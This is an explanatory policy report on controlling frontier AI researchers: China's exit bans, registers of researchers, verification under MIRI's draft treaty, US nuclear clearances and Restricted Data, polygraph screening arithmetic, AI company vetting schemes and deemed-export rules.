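Unlike the Russian rule, which depends on the secrets a person has seen, the Chinese approach can cover someone at a start-up who knows how to train a frontier model but has had no access to state secrets. However, it requires officials to judge who matters in a fast-changing field. They would probably recognise the leaders of a successful laboratory, but they could easily overlook a neuroscientist whose work might lead to brain-like AI.

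China appears to have used employers to find experts in another industry. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, also from unnamed sources, that the Commerce Ministry had asked rare-earth companies to list staff with technical expertise. China leads in rare-earth processing, a physical craft, so keeping its specialists at home may hold rivals back for longer than the same policy would in AI.

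On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials had notified several people and planned to add more names over time. The report again cited unnamed people, who did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone already under restrictions. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

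Requiring approval for relatives' travel could work as it did in the Soviet Union. A researcher who is allowed to attend a conference is more likely to come back if officials keep the family at home. Bloomberg's sources did not say that this was the purpose.

China's outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, also limit companies' ability to send technical personnel abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The rules could make it harder for another start-up to move its core team abroad as Manus did.

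### The exit rules of September 2026

The evidence for the approval system for AI staff comes from press reports, but China has also published general rules on leaving the country. The State Council, China's cabinet, released them on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates the first seven articles.

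Article 4 gives three grounds for an exit ban:

| Ground | Length of ban |
|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that harms national security and interests | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
| Breaking export control, technology transfer or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | No limit stated |

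The technology ground is the most relevant to AI researchers. Government departments such as the Commerce Ministry can impose the ban, and the article does not require a court's approval. On paper, the person must first have broken a rule, so being an important AI researcher is not enough, but the words "or other regulations" give officials considerable discretion. A ban without a stated limit could also last longer than one for fraud.

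Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In those cases, someone might discover a ban only at the airport. Article 3 also allows immigration officers to ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check their reasons for leaving.

Much of this power already existed under a law in force since 2013, which lets central government departments stop citizens who may endanger national security from leaving. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese centre for trade security, concludes that Article 4 of the new rules gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. Critics in UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a Taiwanese article, fear that the rules will legalise a practice that was already opaque. Chinese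 officials gave several reasons for the rules, including that some people leave the country and then illegally transfer technology.

It is too early to tell how widely Chinese officials will use technology as a ground for restricting travel. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that the terms in the rules "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He added that outsiders would learn how China applied them only from actual cases.

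### What keeping experts at home does not stop

Travel controls keep skill inside a country, but they do not stop anyone there from using it. Soviet scientists built hydrogen bombs in closed cities while barred from leaving the country. China likewise wants its AI researchers to keep working, and an engineer who cannot leave Hangzhou can still train models at DeepSeek.

Travel and residence controls also do not stop an individual who has the necessary equipment. If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card would be enough for brain-like AI, a researcher could build it at home without going abroad. Preventing that would require controls on the work itself.

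China's controls also stop less knowledge from leaving the country than the Soviet ones did, because Chinese AI companies still publish. DeepSeek's staff may need permission to visit California, but anyone there can download R1 and read how the company trained it. The controls therefore mainly protect tacit knowledge and unpublished work.

Exit controls would be more useful for preventing AI development if the main AI powers had already agreed to restrict it at home. The controls could then stop experts from taking their skills to a country outside the agreement. Without such an agreement, the United States and China could both bar researchers from leaving and still have enough people to continue AI development, since a frontier team can be small.

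Exit controls could make cheating on an agreement harder to detect. Pasechnik could expose the Soviet biological weapons programme because he got out of the country. An AI researcher who knew about a secret project might also need to leave the country to report it safely, and the government running the project would have a strong reason to refuse permission.

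## Registering AI researchers and checking what they work on

Exit controls keep AI researchers in the country but give a government little information about their work. To check that work, officials would need a list of the important researchers and some way to find out what they are doing.

### Designing a register

The hardest decision is who must register. A government could use four tests, each of which makes different mistakes.

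| Who must register | Who the test misses | Who it sweeps in |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of named AI companies | Academics, staff of new companies, people who have left | Engineers who maintain billing systems or websites |
| Authors of AI papers | Staff of closed companies, who publish little | Students, and scientists who use AI to study something else |
| People with access to a frontier model's training code | Anyone developing a new method independently | System administrators and security staff |
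| People who have done frontier research before | Newcomers | People who left the field years ago |

Employers could do most of the registering under the first test, because they already have staff lists. Publication records are public, but the second test would encourage secrecy, because researchers could avoid it by not publishing. The third test is a better guide to skill than job titles are, as long as the code is private. If it also covered open models such as DeepSeek's R1, it could include many of the 8 million people who, according to Scher and colleagues, used the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2025.

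A register that combined records of employment, code access and past work would cover most of the people who build today's models. It would still miss a neuroscientist working on brain-like AI at home, unless it also covered much of neuroscience.

Each entry could list only a researcher's name, employer, field and current projects. Keeping entries up to date is harder, but updates could follow the kind of schedule proposed for registering chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require countries to update their lists of large chip clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. If 25% as many people as are in the pool joined it each year and 10% left, a register updated every 90 days would miss about 6% of the pool just before each update, compared with 22% for one updated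 yearly.

Few people should have access to the register, because a list of people who can build frontier AI would also help spies and rival recruiters. Most officials could work with totals alone, but inspectors would need names to arrange interviews.

Penalties for failing to register would also be hard to set. A small fine would not deter someone running a secret project. A prison sentence might, but most people who broke the rule would probably have changed jobs and forgotten to report it. It would make more sense to fine people for late paperwork and reserve severe penalties for hiding prohibited work.

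### Two versions of the MIRI proposal

The most developed proposal for checking researchers' work is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI posted in November 2025. The book's draft is similar. Neither sets up a formal register of people, but both would require each country to have an agency that maintains "awareness of and relationships with" researchers working close to restricted topics, which it could hardly do without a list of them.

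Article VIII of the November paper defines restricted research to include training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop. The definition also covers better AI chips, better ways to make them, and ways to train general-purpose AI outside monitored facilities. An international office would divide this research into controlled work, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to prevent. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

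Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities. Officials would struggle to apply this exemption in advance. The Transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, so a reviewer in 2017 might well have treated their project as an application. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the main difficulties in verifying a treaty.

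Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, the domestic agency would penalise violations and give researchers a secure place to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. International checks could include interviews, auditors based in high-risk organisations, and monitoring of people who have worked on restricted topics or work on closely related ones. The two drafts differ on several important details.

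| Provision | Book's draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI research outside machine learning | All restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance superintelligence |
| What inspectors monitor | Researchers' employment and whereabouts | Researchers' employment |
| Who conducts interviews and supplies auditors | A new international agency | The United States and China |
| Who approves a short-notice inspection | A majority of a 15-member council | A consensus of a council that initially has two members, the United States and China |

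The first difference matters most for brain-like AI. The paper's rule would require officials to recognise that a method was likely to lead to superintelligence, but Byrnes expects such a method to look unimpressive until it is almost finished. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem by restricting every approach outside machine learning, including much harmless research.

The paper's version is much less intrusive because it leaves out researchers' whereabouts. An agency could follow their employment through company reports. But it could not tell from those reports whether a researcher with an approved job was also working on a prohibited project in the evenings.

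If the United States and China did the work themselves, they could use their existing intelligence services, and neither would have to trust a new agency. However, the consensus rule would let either government veto an inspection on its own territory. Article X of the paper also requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments. If that included researchers' names and employment, each government would learn who had valuable skills in the other country and who had just lost a job. The sharing requirement would be hard to reconcile with Article IX, which calls for as much confidentiality as possible.

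### The precedents claimed for Article IX

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues claim precedents for most of these measures. They model the domestic agencies on the US Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency, which already deal with researchers whose work borders on nuclear secrets. For penalties, they cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

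Their precedent for interviews is a 1997 model agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets inspectors question the operators of nuclear sites while looking for undeclared material. The agreement is a good precedent for the right to ask questions but a weaker one for getting reliable answers, because a nuclear inspector can also take measurements, while an AI researcher's unwritten idea leaves nothing to measure.

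The precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. This example is better evidence for paying experts than for watching them, because the scientists had something to gain from taking part. A researcher whose field had just become illegal might have much less reason to cooperate.

### Checks that depend on people

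Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find a secret project. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would not pay a fine, so an AI scheme would need its own fund to reward informants.

Informants might also have to flee, so Scher proposes offering asylum to them and their families. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors and close relatives a year, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Governments may find it harder to accept cash rewards, which could look like paying citizens to betray their country. Whistleblowing also works better against large projects, where many people could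 inform, than against a researcher working alone, who need not tell anyone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for interviews, since it gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But if that country were running a secret project, the researcher would have to expose it in front of the country's officials. Lie detectors might add a little information, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

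Staff attestations would be a cheap check. Five or more employees from different parts of an organisation would periodically sign a statement that it was not doing or planning any restricted research. American company law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher concedes that a highly competent adversary would defeat this check. A company could choose five people who knew nothing about any restricted project, although some of them might ask questions before signing.

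Full-time auditors would be harder to fool. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has based inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But an AI auditor's job would be less settled than a reactor inspector's, because AI research changes constantly and a prohibited training method may look much like a permitted one. The auditors would therefore need some of the researchers' scarce expertise, and they would learn valuable company secrets.

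Scher prefers automated code review for organisations that have declared themselves. The reviewing AI could show a human only the suspected violations. Inspectors would still have to make sure that it reviewed all the relevant code and that it was competent and had not been compromised.

Researchers might also have to submit their plans before starting work. In the United States, ethics boards already review studies on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials. Advance review would mainly prevent accidental violations, since someone planning a secret project would not file a plan. But it would also make it harder for violators to claim they had misunderstood the rules. Its main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to, as the Transformer shows.

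A stronger measure would be sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project and arrest researchers who agree to join. Police use similar methods against drug dealers and terrorists. Stings could make recruiting for real secret projects riskier, but they would also give researchers a reason to distrust ordinary job offers.

### What would remain after a ban

Making the research illegal might achieve more than any of these checks, because most researchers want to obey the law and investors would avoid the field. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the ban.

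If the pool were 20,000 people, towards the lower end of Scher's range, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 full-time researchers. For comparison, DeepSeek credited 199 people on its V3 model. The number of violators could exceed 2,000 if many worked only part-time, and they would probably be scattered and afraid to share results.

The effect on progress depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low estimate for language models. The table shows how long a thousandfold reduction would take if the rate of progress were proportional to effort, and how long if it were proportional only to the square root of effort because large groups duplicate work.

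| Effort remaining | Full-time equivalent from 20,000 | Years if proportional | Years if square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 63 | 20 |
| 1% | 200 | 629 | 63 |

Even the worst of these cases would more than triple the time available. But the calculation assumes that people do the research and that progress is gradual. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A ban would make such a discovery less likely in any given year, but one small group could still make it.

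The remaining researchers would be much more dangerous if frontier AI needed little compute, because they would have no data centre for inspectors to find. Byrnes's upper estimate for the last step, from an impressive first version to superintelligence, is 30 person-years, which ten people could complete in three years. A ban that removed 99% of the research effort could therefore stop the development of language models without stopping brain-like AI.

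### Repression, capture and other objections

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could apply the restrictions badly. But he argues that the risks differ greatly between mechanisms. Whistleblower channels, for example, intrude very little and would be difficult to use against dissidents, while other mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards.

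That is a good reason to start with whistleblowers, but it doesn't make a register safe. A government that knew where every AI researcher worked could pressure those who criticised it, even if officials had created the register for a good purpose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* responds more directly to the accusation of authoritarianism. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence could give permanent power to between one and ten people. This answer will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is a serious possibility, because others would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a danger they don't believe in.

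Published criticism mostly addresses related proposals. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) calls an earlier MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that the proposed remedy may be worse than the problem. It mainly criticises hardware surveillance and kill switches, but its objection to unprecedented government power applies at least as strongly to monitoring people. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a ban proposed by the Future of Life Institute futile and potentially dangerous.

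A more specific objection is that a domestic regulator may be unaware of a dangerous project or complicit in it. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum essay on how treaties might fail in China, raises this possibility and cites the Chinese securities regulator, which blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute in 2020 after pressure from the central authorities. An agency that yields to such pressure could not be relied on to report its own government's secret laboratory. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even clearer warning. It continued for two decades after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*. That treaty had no system of verification, so the case supports using foreign inspectors more than it supports relying on domestic ones.

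The same essay predicts that US courts would reject a ban on publishing new algorithms. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. A register that recorded only employment might survive a First Amendment challenge that would defeat Article VIII's limits on teaching and publishing.

None of these checks would reliably find a person working alone on an ordinary computer. Monitoring home computers might, if it were possible, but Scher and colleagues reject it as morally undesirable. They want to restrict research early partly so that AI development never becomes cheap enough for governments to consider such monitoring.

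## Nuclear clearances and Restricted Data as a model for vetting AI researchers

A register can show a government who the AI experts are, but not which of them it can trust. The United States has faced that problem in nuclear weapons work since the 1940s. It responds by investigating people before giving them a security clearance, and by making information about nuclear weapons secret by law, no matter who produces it.

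### From questionnaire to appeal

The Energy Department, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, issues two main clearances. An L covers less sensitive nuclear information, and a Q covers the most sensitive, including weapons designs. Applicants need a job that requires this access and must normally be US citizens.

Applicants first fill out the SF-86, a long government questionnaire about their homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for a Q clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then judges the case against SEAD-4, a set of 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money trouble and careless handling of secrets. A problem does not always disqualify an applicant, and someone who admits a debt and is paying it off has a much better chance than someone who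 hid it.

After approval, automated checks continue to look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. The department's rules, *Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter or Special Nuclear Material* (eCFR), require "full, frank, and truthful answers" at every stage, including this continuous vetting.

According to the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security Hearings*, both department staff and contractors' employees can contest the decision if the department is inclined to reject them for a clearance. They can ask a manager to decide from the file, normally within 15 days, or argue their case before an administrative judge. ClearanceJobs' *Navigating DOE Security Clearance Appeals* (2025) recommends the hearing in most cases. Anyone who loses at the hearing can appeal to a panel inside the department, but courts seldom overturn the result, because the Supreme Court held in 1988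 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

A Q clearance requires the same level of investigation as an ordinary Top Secret clearance, and an L clearance the same level as a Secret one. The Energy Department decides its own clearance cases, so the Defense Department processing times that ClearanceJobs reported for industry applicants are only a rough guide to how long a Q or L takes.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
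|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Judgement | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

More than half the wait comes after the investigators finish. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which tracks reform of federal vetting, gives much shorter average investigation times for early 2026, at 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, but these averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has also found errors in the government's timeliness statistics, some caused by a calculation mistake at the main investigating agency.

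The system's capacity is less of a problem than its speed. About 4.2 million people were eligible for some kind of American clearance in 2019, so adding the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the frontier AI companies would increase the total by about 0.1 per cent.

### Information that is secret from the start

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until officials declassify it, whereas most other government information is secret only if an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied the category to all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The 1954 Act kept this approach but let private companies build reactors and see some Restricted Data if they had permits.

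Neither Act limited the category to information the government had produced. The bomb design from the Nth Country Experiment was therefore Restricted Data, even though its designers had used unclassified sources. In 2001 the Energy Department applied the category to parts of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers that an Australian company had developed.

The law also lets the attorney general ask a court to forbid a disclosure before it happens. The best-known test of this power came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its writer, Howard Morland, was a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training and no clearance. He had worked out the main principles from public sources, factory tours and interviews.

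The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, even if Morland had obtained every fact lawfully, and could help other countries build the bomb. The magazine replied that the ideas were already available and that the First Amendment protected it from censorship before publication. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, sided with the government. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that mistakenly allowing publication, which could contribute to nuclear war, would be worse than mistakenly curtailing the magazine's rights.

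The secret did not last. A researcher helping the defence found a report with similar information, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

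The government had delayed one magazine by about six months but could not stop other people from reaching the same conclusions. The case also left open whether the Constitution lets the government censor ideas that private citizens develop themselves. Any similar law for AI would face the same uncertainty, and AI researchers could also cite the 1996 ruling that source code is speech.

### Two spies who passed and a director who failed

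Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos in 1944 with the British scientific team. British security officers had received reports of his communist past, but cleared him for secret work because Britain needed physicists and they thought the risk was acceptable. The Americans relied on British assurances. Fuchs spied for years and confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet messages that pointed to him.

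Theodore Hall's case shows a different weakness. Los Alamos hired him from Harvard at 18, and he offered his services to the Soviet Union within the year. A more careful background check might have found left-wing friends, but it could not have found a plan to spy that he had not yet made. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because the evidence came from the same secret codebreaking. The public learned of his spying in the mid-1990s.

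J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had communist friends and relatives, but the army cleared him in 1943 over the objections of its security officers. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. His opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb had by then made him powerful enemies. A three-member board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, citing his attitude to the hydrogen bomb among its reasons. The commission upheld the decision four to one in June 1954.

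Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing was unfair. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence against him. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision to revoke his clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. An AI researcher who opposed a government programme could lose a clearance in the same way.

These cases are poor evidence of how well clearances work today. Wartime officials were hiring thousands of people in a hurry, and nobody knows how many would-be spies the checks turned away. But Hall's case is a good reason to keep checking people after hiring them. More recently, a Google engineer began copying confidential files about three years after joining the company, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

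### Finding ten spies among ten thousand employees

Even a fairly accurate test mostly flags innocent people when spies are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. The example set the polygraph's accuracy at 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The Council expected the test to be less accurate than that in practice.

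Suppose that examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies. At this setting it also flags about 16% of innocent people:

Spies flagged = 10 × 0.80 = 8

Innocent people flagged = 9,990 × 0.16 ≈ 1,598

Only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200. A more lenient setting would flag just 39 innocent people, but it would catch only 2 of the 10 spies.

The low number of spies matters more here than the quality of the test. If half of the 10,000 were guilty, as might happen among criminal suspects, the stricter setting would flag 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those who failed would be guilty. So a polygraph could be useful in a criminal investigation but a bad way to screen employees.

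The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. The table uses the stricter setting throughout. The numbers of AI spies are assumptions, and the fractions are averages over many such groups.

| Group | Spies present | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 government employees | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| 5,000 frontier AI staff | 5 | 4 | 799 | 200 |
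| 100 staff who can move model weights | 0.1 | 0.08 | 16 | 200 |
| The same 100, if spies seek out these jobs | 1 | 0.8 | 16 | 20 |

Screening fewer people helps mainly because a company can investigate 16 people properly, while investigating 799 would disrupt its work. It improves the odds that someone who fails is a spy only if the small group attracts more than its share of spies, which is plausible for people who handle model weights.

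The National Research Council stressed that the problem affects any test of similar accuracy, so new technology for spotting liars would not avoid it. Spies can also train to beat a polygraph. The council thought polygraphs might still deter some spies and prompt confessions, but advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Unlike polygraphs, background investigations turn up facts that someone can check, but nobody has measured how accurately they identify future spies.

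The test may also be less accurate for some groups. According to the council, some evidence suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react in the way examiners expect of liars. Chinese-born researchers, who already face suspicion in American AI companies, might therefore fail more often than equally honest colleagues.

### What AI companies have and have not adopted

American AI companies have been checking staff more closely for at least two years. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening because of fears of Chinese espionage, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partnerships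 could include help with personnel vetting.

The memorandum does not require any company to take part, and it neither sets a standard for passing nor creates a new clearance. It calls for a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help with national security work, which might give officials a list of useful people who have volunteered. The 120 days ran out in early October, but neither the government nor the companies appear to have announced a vetting partnership.

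In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose matching the depth of vetting to the damage an employee could do. Most foreign staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber skills, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would undergo something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, the SEAD-4 guidelines and continuous checks.

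The most detailed private scheme is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It sets out how a company might resist a spying operation with 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. It assigns every job to one of five levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, people at the top two levels also have interviews, and obligations increase with access.

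| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Keep information confidential and accept monitoring |
| 3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Report travel and accept that some actions need two people's approval |
| 5 | Follow special rules for guarding model weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

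Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against such an opponent, because companies cannot see the records that government investigators use. But government help may be slow. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to its highest level of security within six months, while an initial Top Secret clearance takes about eight. So a company would have to start clearing people well before it knew it needed the clearances.

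State law can also hinder vetting. If an employer in California hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs.

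Either change would make it easier to investigate a spy but harder for an innocent employee to correct a mistake. Khawam and Schnabel do not propose an appeals process. Under their plan, a researcher could lose access without the hearing that an Energy Department employee could demand, and because of evidence that neither the researcher nor the employer had seen.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia in October 2026 made the issue more urgent. Prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign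 government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

If the accusation is true, a rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts might have given OpenAI a warning, or at least grounds to dismiss him for breaking it. A check aimed only at foreigners under export law could have missed him. Mint's *AI national security threat* notes that he was a permanent resident of the United States, and export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens. The normal citizenship rule for clearances would have excluded him, along with every honest colleague who was a permanent resident.

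### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear weapons research began as a government project. The army built the laboratories, hired the scientists and controlled the uranium and plutonium, so a physicist without a clearance had almost nothing to work with. By contrast, an AI researcher who fails vetting at a company such as OpenAI can stay in the field by downloading an open model, renting chips and working from published papers.

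Government secrecy also came before most of the nuclear knowledge it was meant to protect. AI researchers, by contrast, have already published the Transformer, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method and thousands of other results. A new law could not make these secret, though it could apply to future discoveries. In 1946, Congress could restrict information about fissile material and bombs without making most of physics secret, but a definition broad enough to include the next important AI training method would also cover much ordinary university research.

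Companies also have less reason than a weapons laboratory to accept the delays and secrecy that clearances bring. The research cultures of OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of academia, where people discuss their work freely, and both companies use that openness to attract staff. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A government laboratory has no competitor that will hire away its staff and overtake it while they wait for clearances.

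The large number of foreign staff at AI companies is a serious obstacle, though the wartime nuclear program was more open to foreigners than the modern citizenship rule suggests. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. Officials made exceptions because they needed the scientists. AI companies would need far more exceptions, since 38% of the leading AI authors at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Some have since become citizens, but a citizenship requirement for all frontier work would still exclude many people the companies could not quickly replace.

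### Vetting only a few jobs

Supporters of graded vetting can answer many of these objections by proposing the strictest checks for only a small number of people. A company can protect its model weights without clearing every researcher. If only 100 people can copy the weights, the company can investigate them thoroughly, have them work in pairs and leave most foreign staff in their current jobs.

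This works only if the other employees cannot reach the secrets. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone who could read the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to five people familiar with its practices. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security, one person told Reuters. Such changes may protect more than vetting does, because they also limit what an outsider can steal. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' accounts and reached the shared repository.

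Algorithmic insights are harder to confine than model weights. Weights can be locked away, but the researchers who develop a training method have to understand, discuss and test it. A scheme that vetted only the people who guard the weights would therefore leave out most of those who know how to train the next model. Extending it to the researchers would bring back the false alarms and delays that the smaller scheme avoids.

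That limitation becomes more serious if training comes to need little computing power. Stolen weights are valuable today because replacing them takes a large data centre. If brain-like AI needed only a gaming graphics card, guarding weights would accomplish little, and the inventor might have no employer to demand a clearance. Only a law like the one on Restricted Data would apply to such a person, and it would work only if the inventor recognised that the idea was secret and chose not to publish it.

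## Export rules that apply to knowledge and people

Export law covers people whom a clearance system would not, because it applies to unclassified commercial technology. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, American law may treat the conversation as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The company can still hire the colleague, but it may need a government licence before it shares the technology.

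### How the deemed-export rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a deemed export happens when someone passes technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

Technology means the information needed to develop, make or use a product, including how to install and repair it. It can be a drawing or a spoken explanation. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. The rule leaves out object code, the form that a computer runs.

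Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a company releases technology if a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or through a spoken or written exchange. Sharing a password that leads to a release needs the same permission as the release itself. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having access that the person never uses.

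The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, or people with protected status as refugees or asylees. For everyone else, their most recent citizenship or permanent residency usually determines which country the technology counts as exported to. For example, BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* treat an Indian citizen who becomes British and keeps both passports as British. The separate rules for military technology are stricter and count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

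The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. This depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled products and technologies and the reasons for controlling them. Technology that is under BIS's authority but not on the list can go to most countries without a licence.

An application includes the person's work history, usually taken from a CV. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review it too. Officials consider how sensitive the technology is and whether the person is likely to pass it on. If someone's nationality is unclear, BIS looks at where their family, money and professional ties are. It can also attach conditions to the licence, such as barring the person from certain files.

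### One engineer at an AI company

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa joins an American company that trains language models and also designs satellite chips. One of the chips resists radiation, and chips of that type are on the control list.

| What the company shows her | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper on reinforcement learning | No | The rules exclude published information |
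| Unpublished code for training a language model | Normally no | The control list has no entry for it |
| A finished program, as object code only | No | The deemed-export rule leaves out object code |
| Design files for the radiation-resistant chip | Yes | Sending them to China would need a licence |

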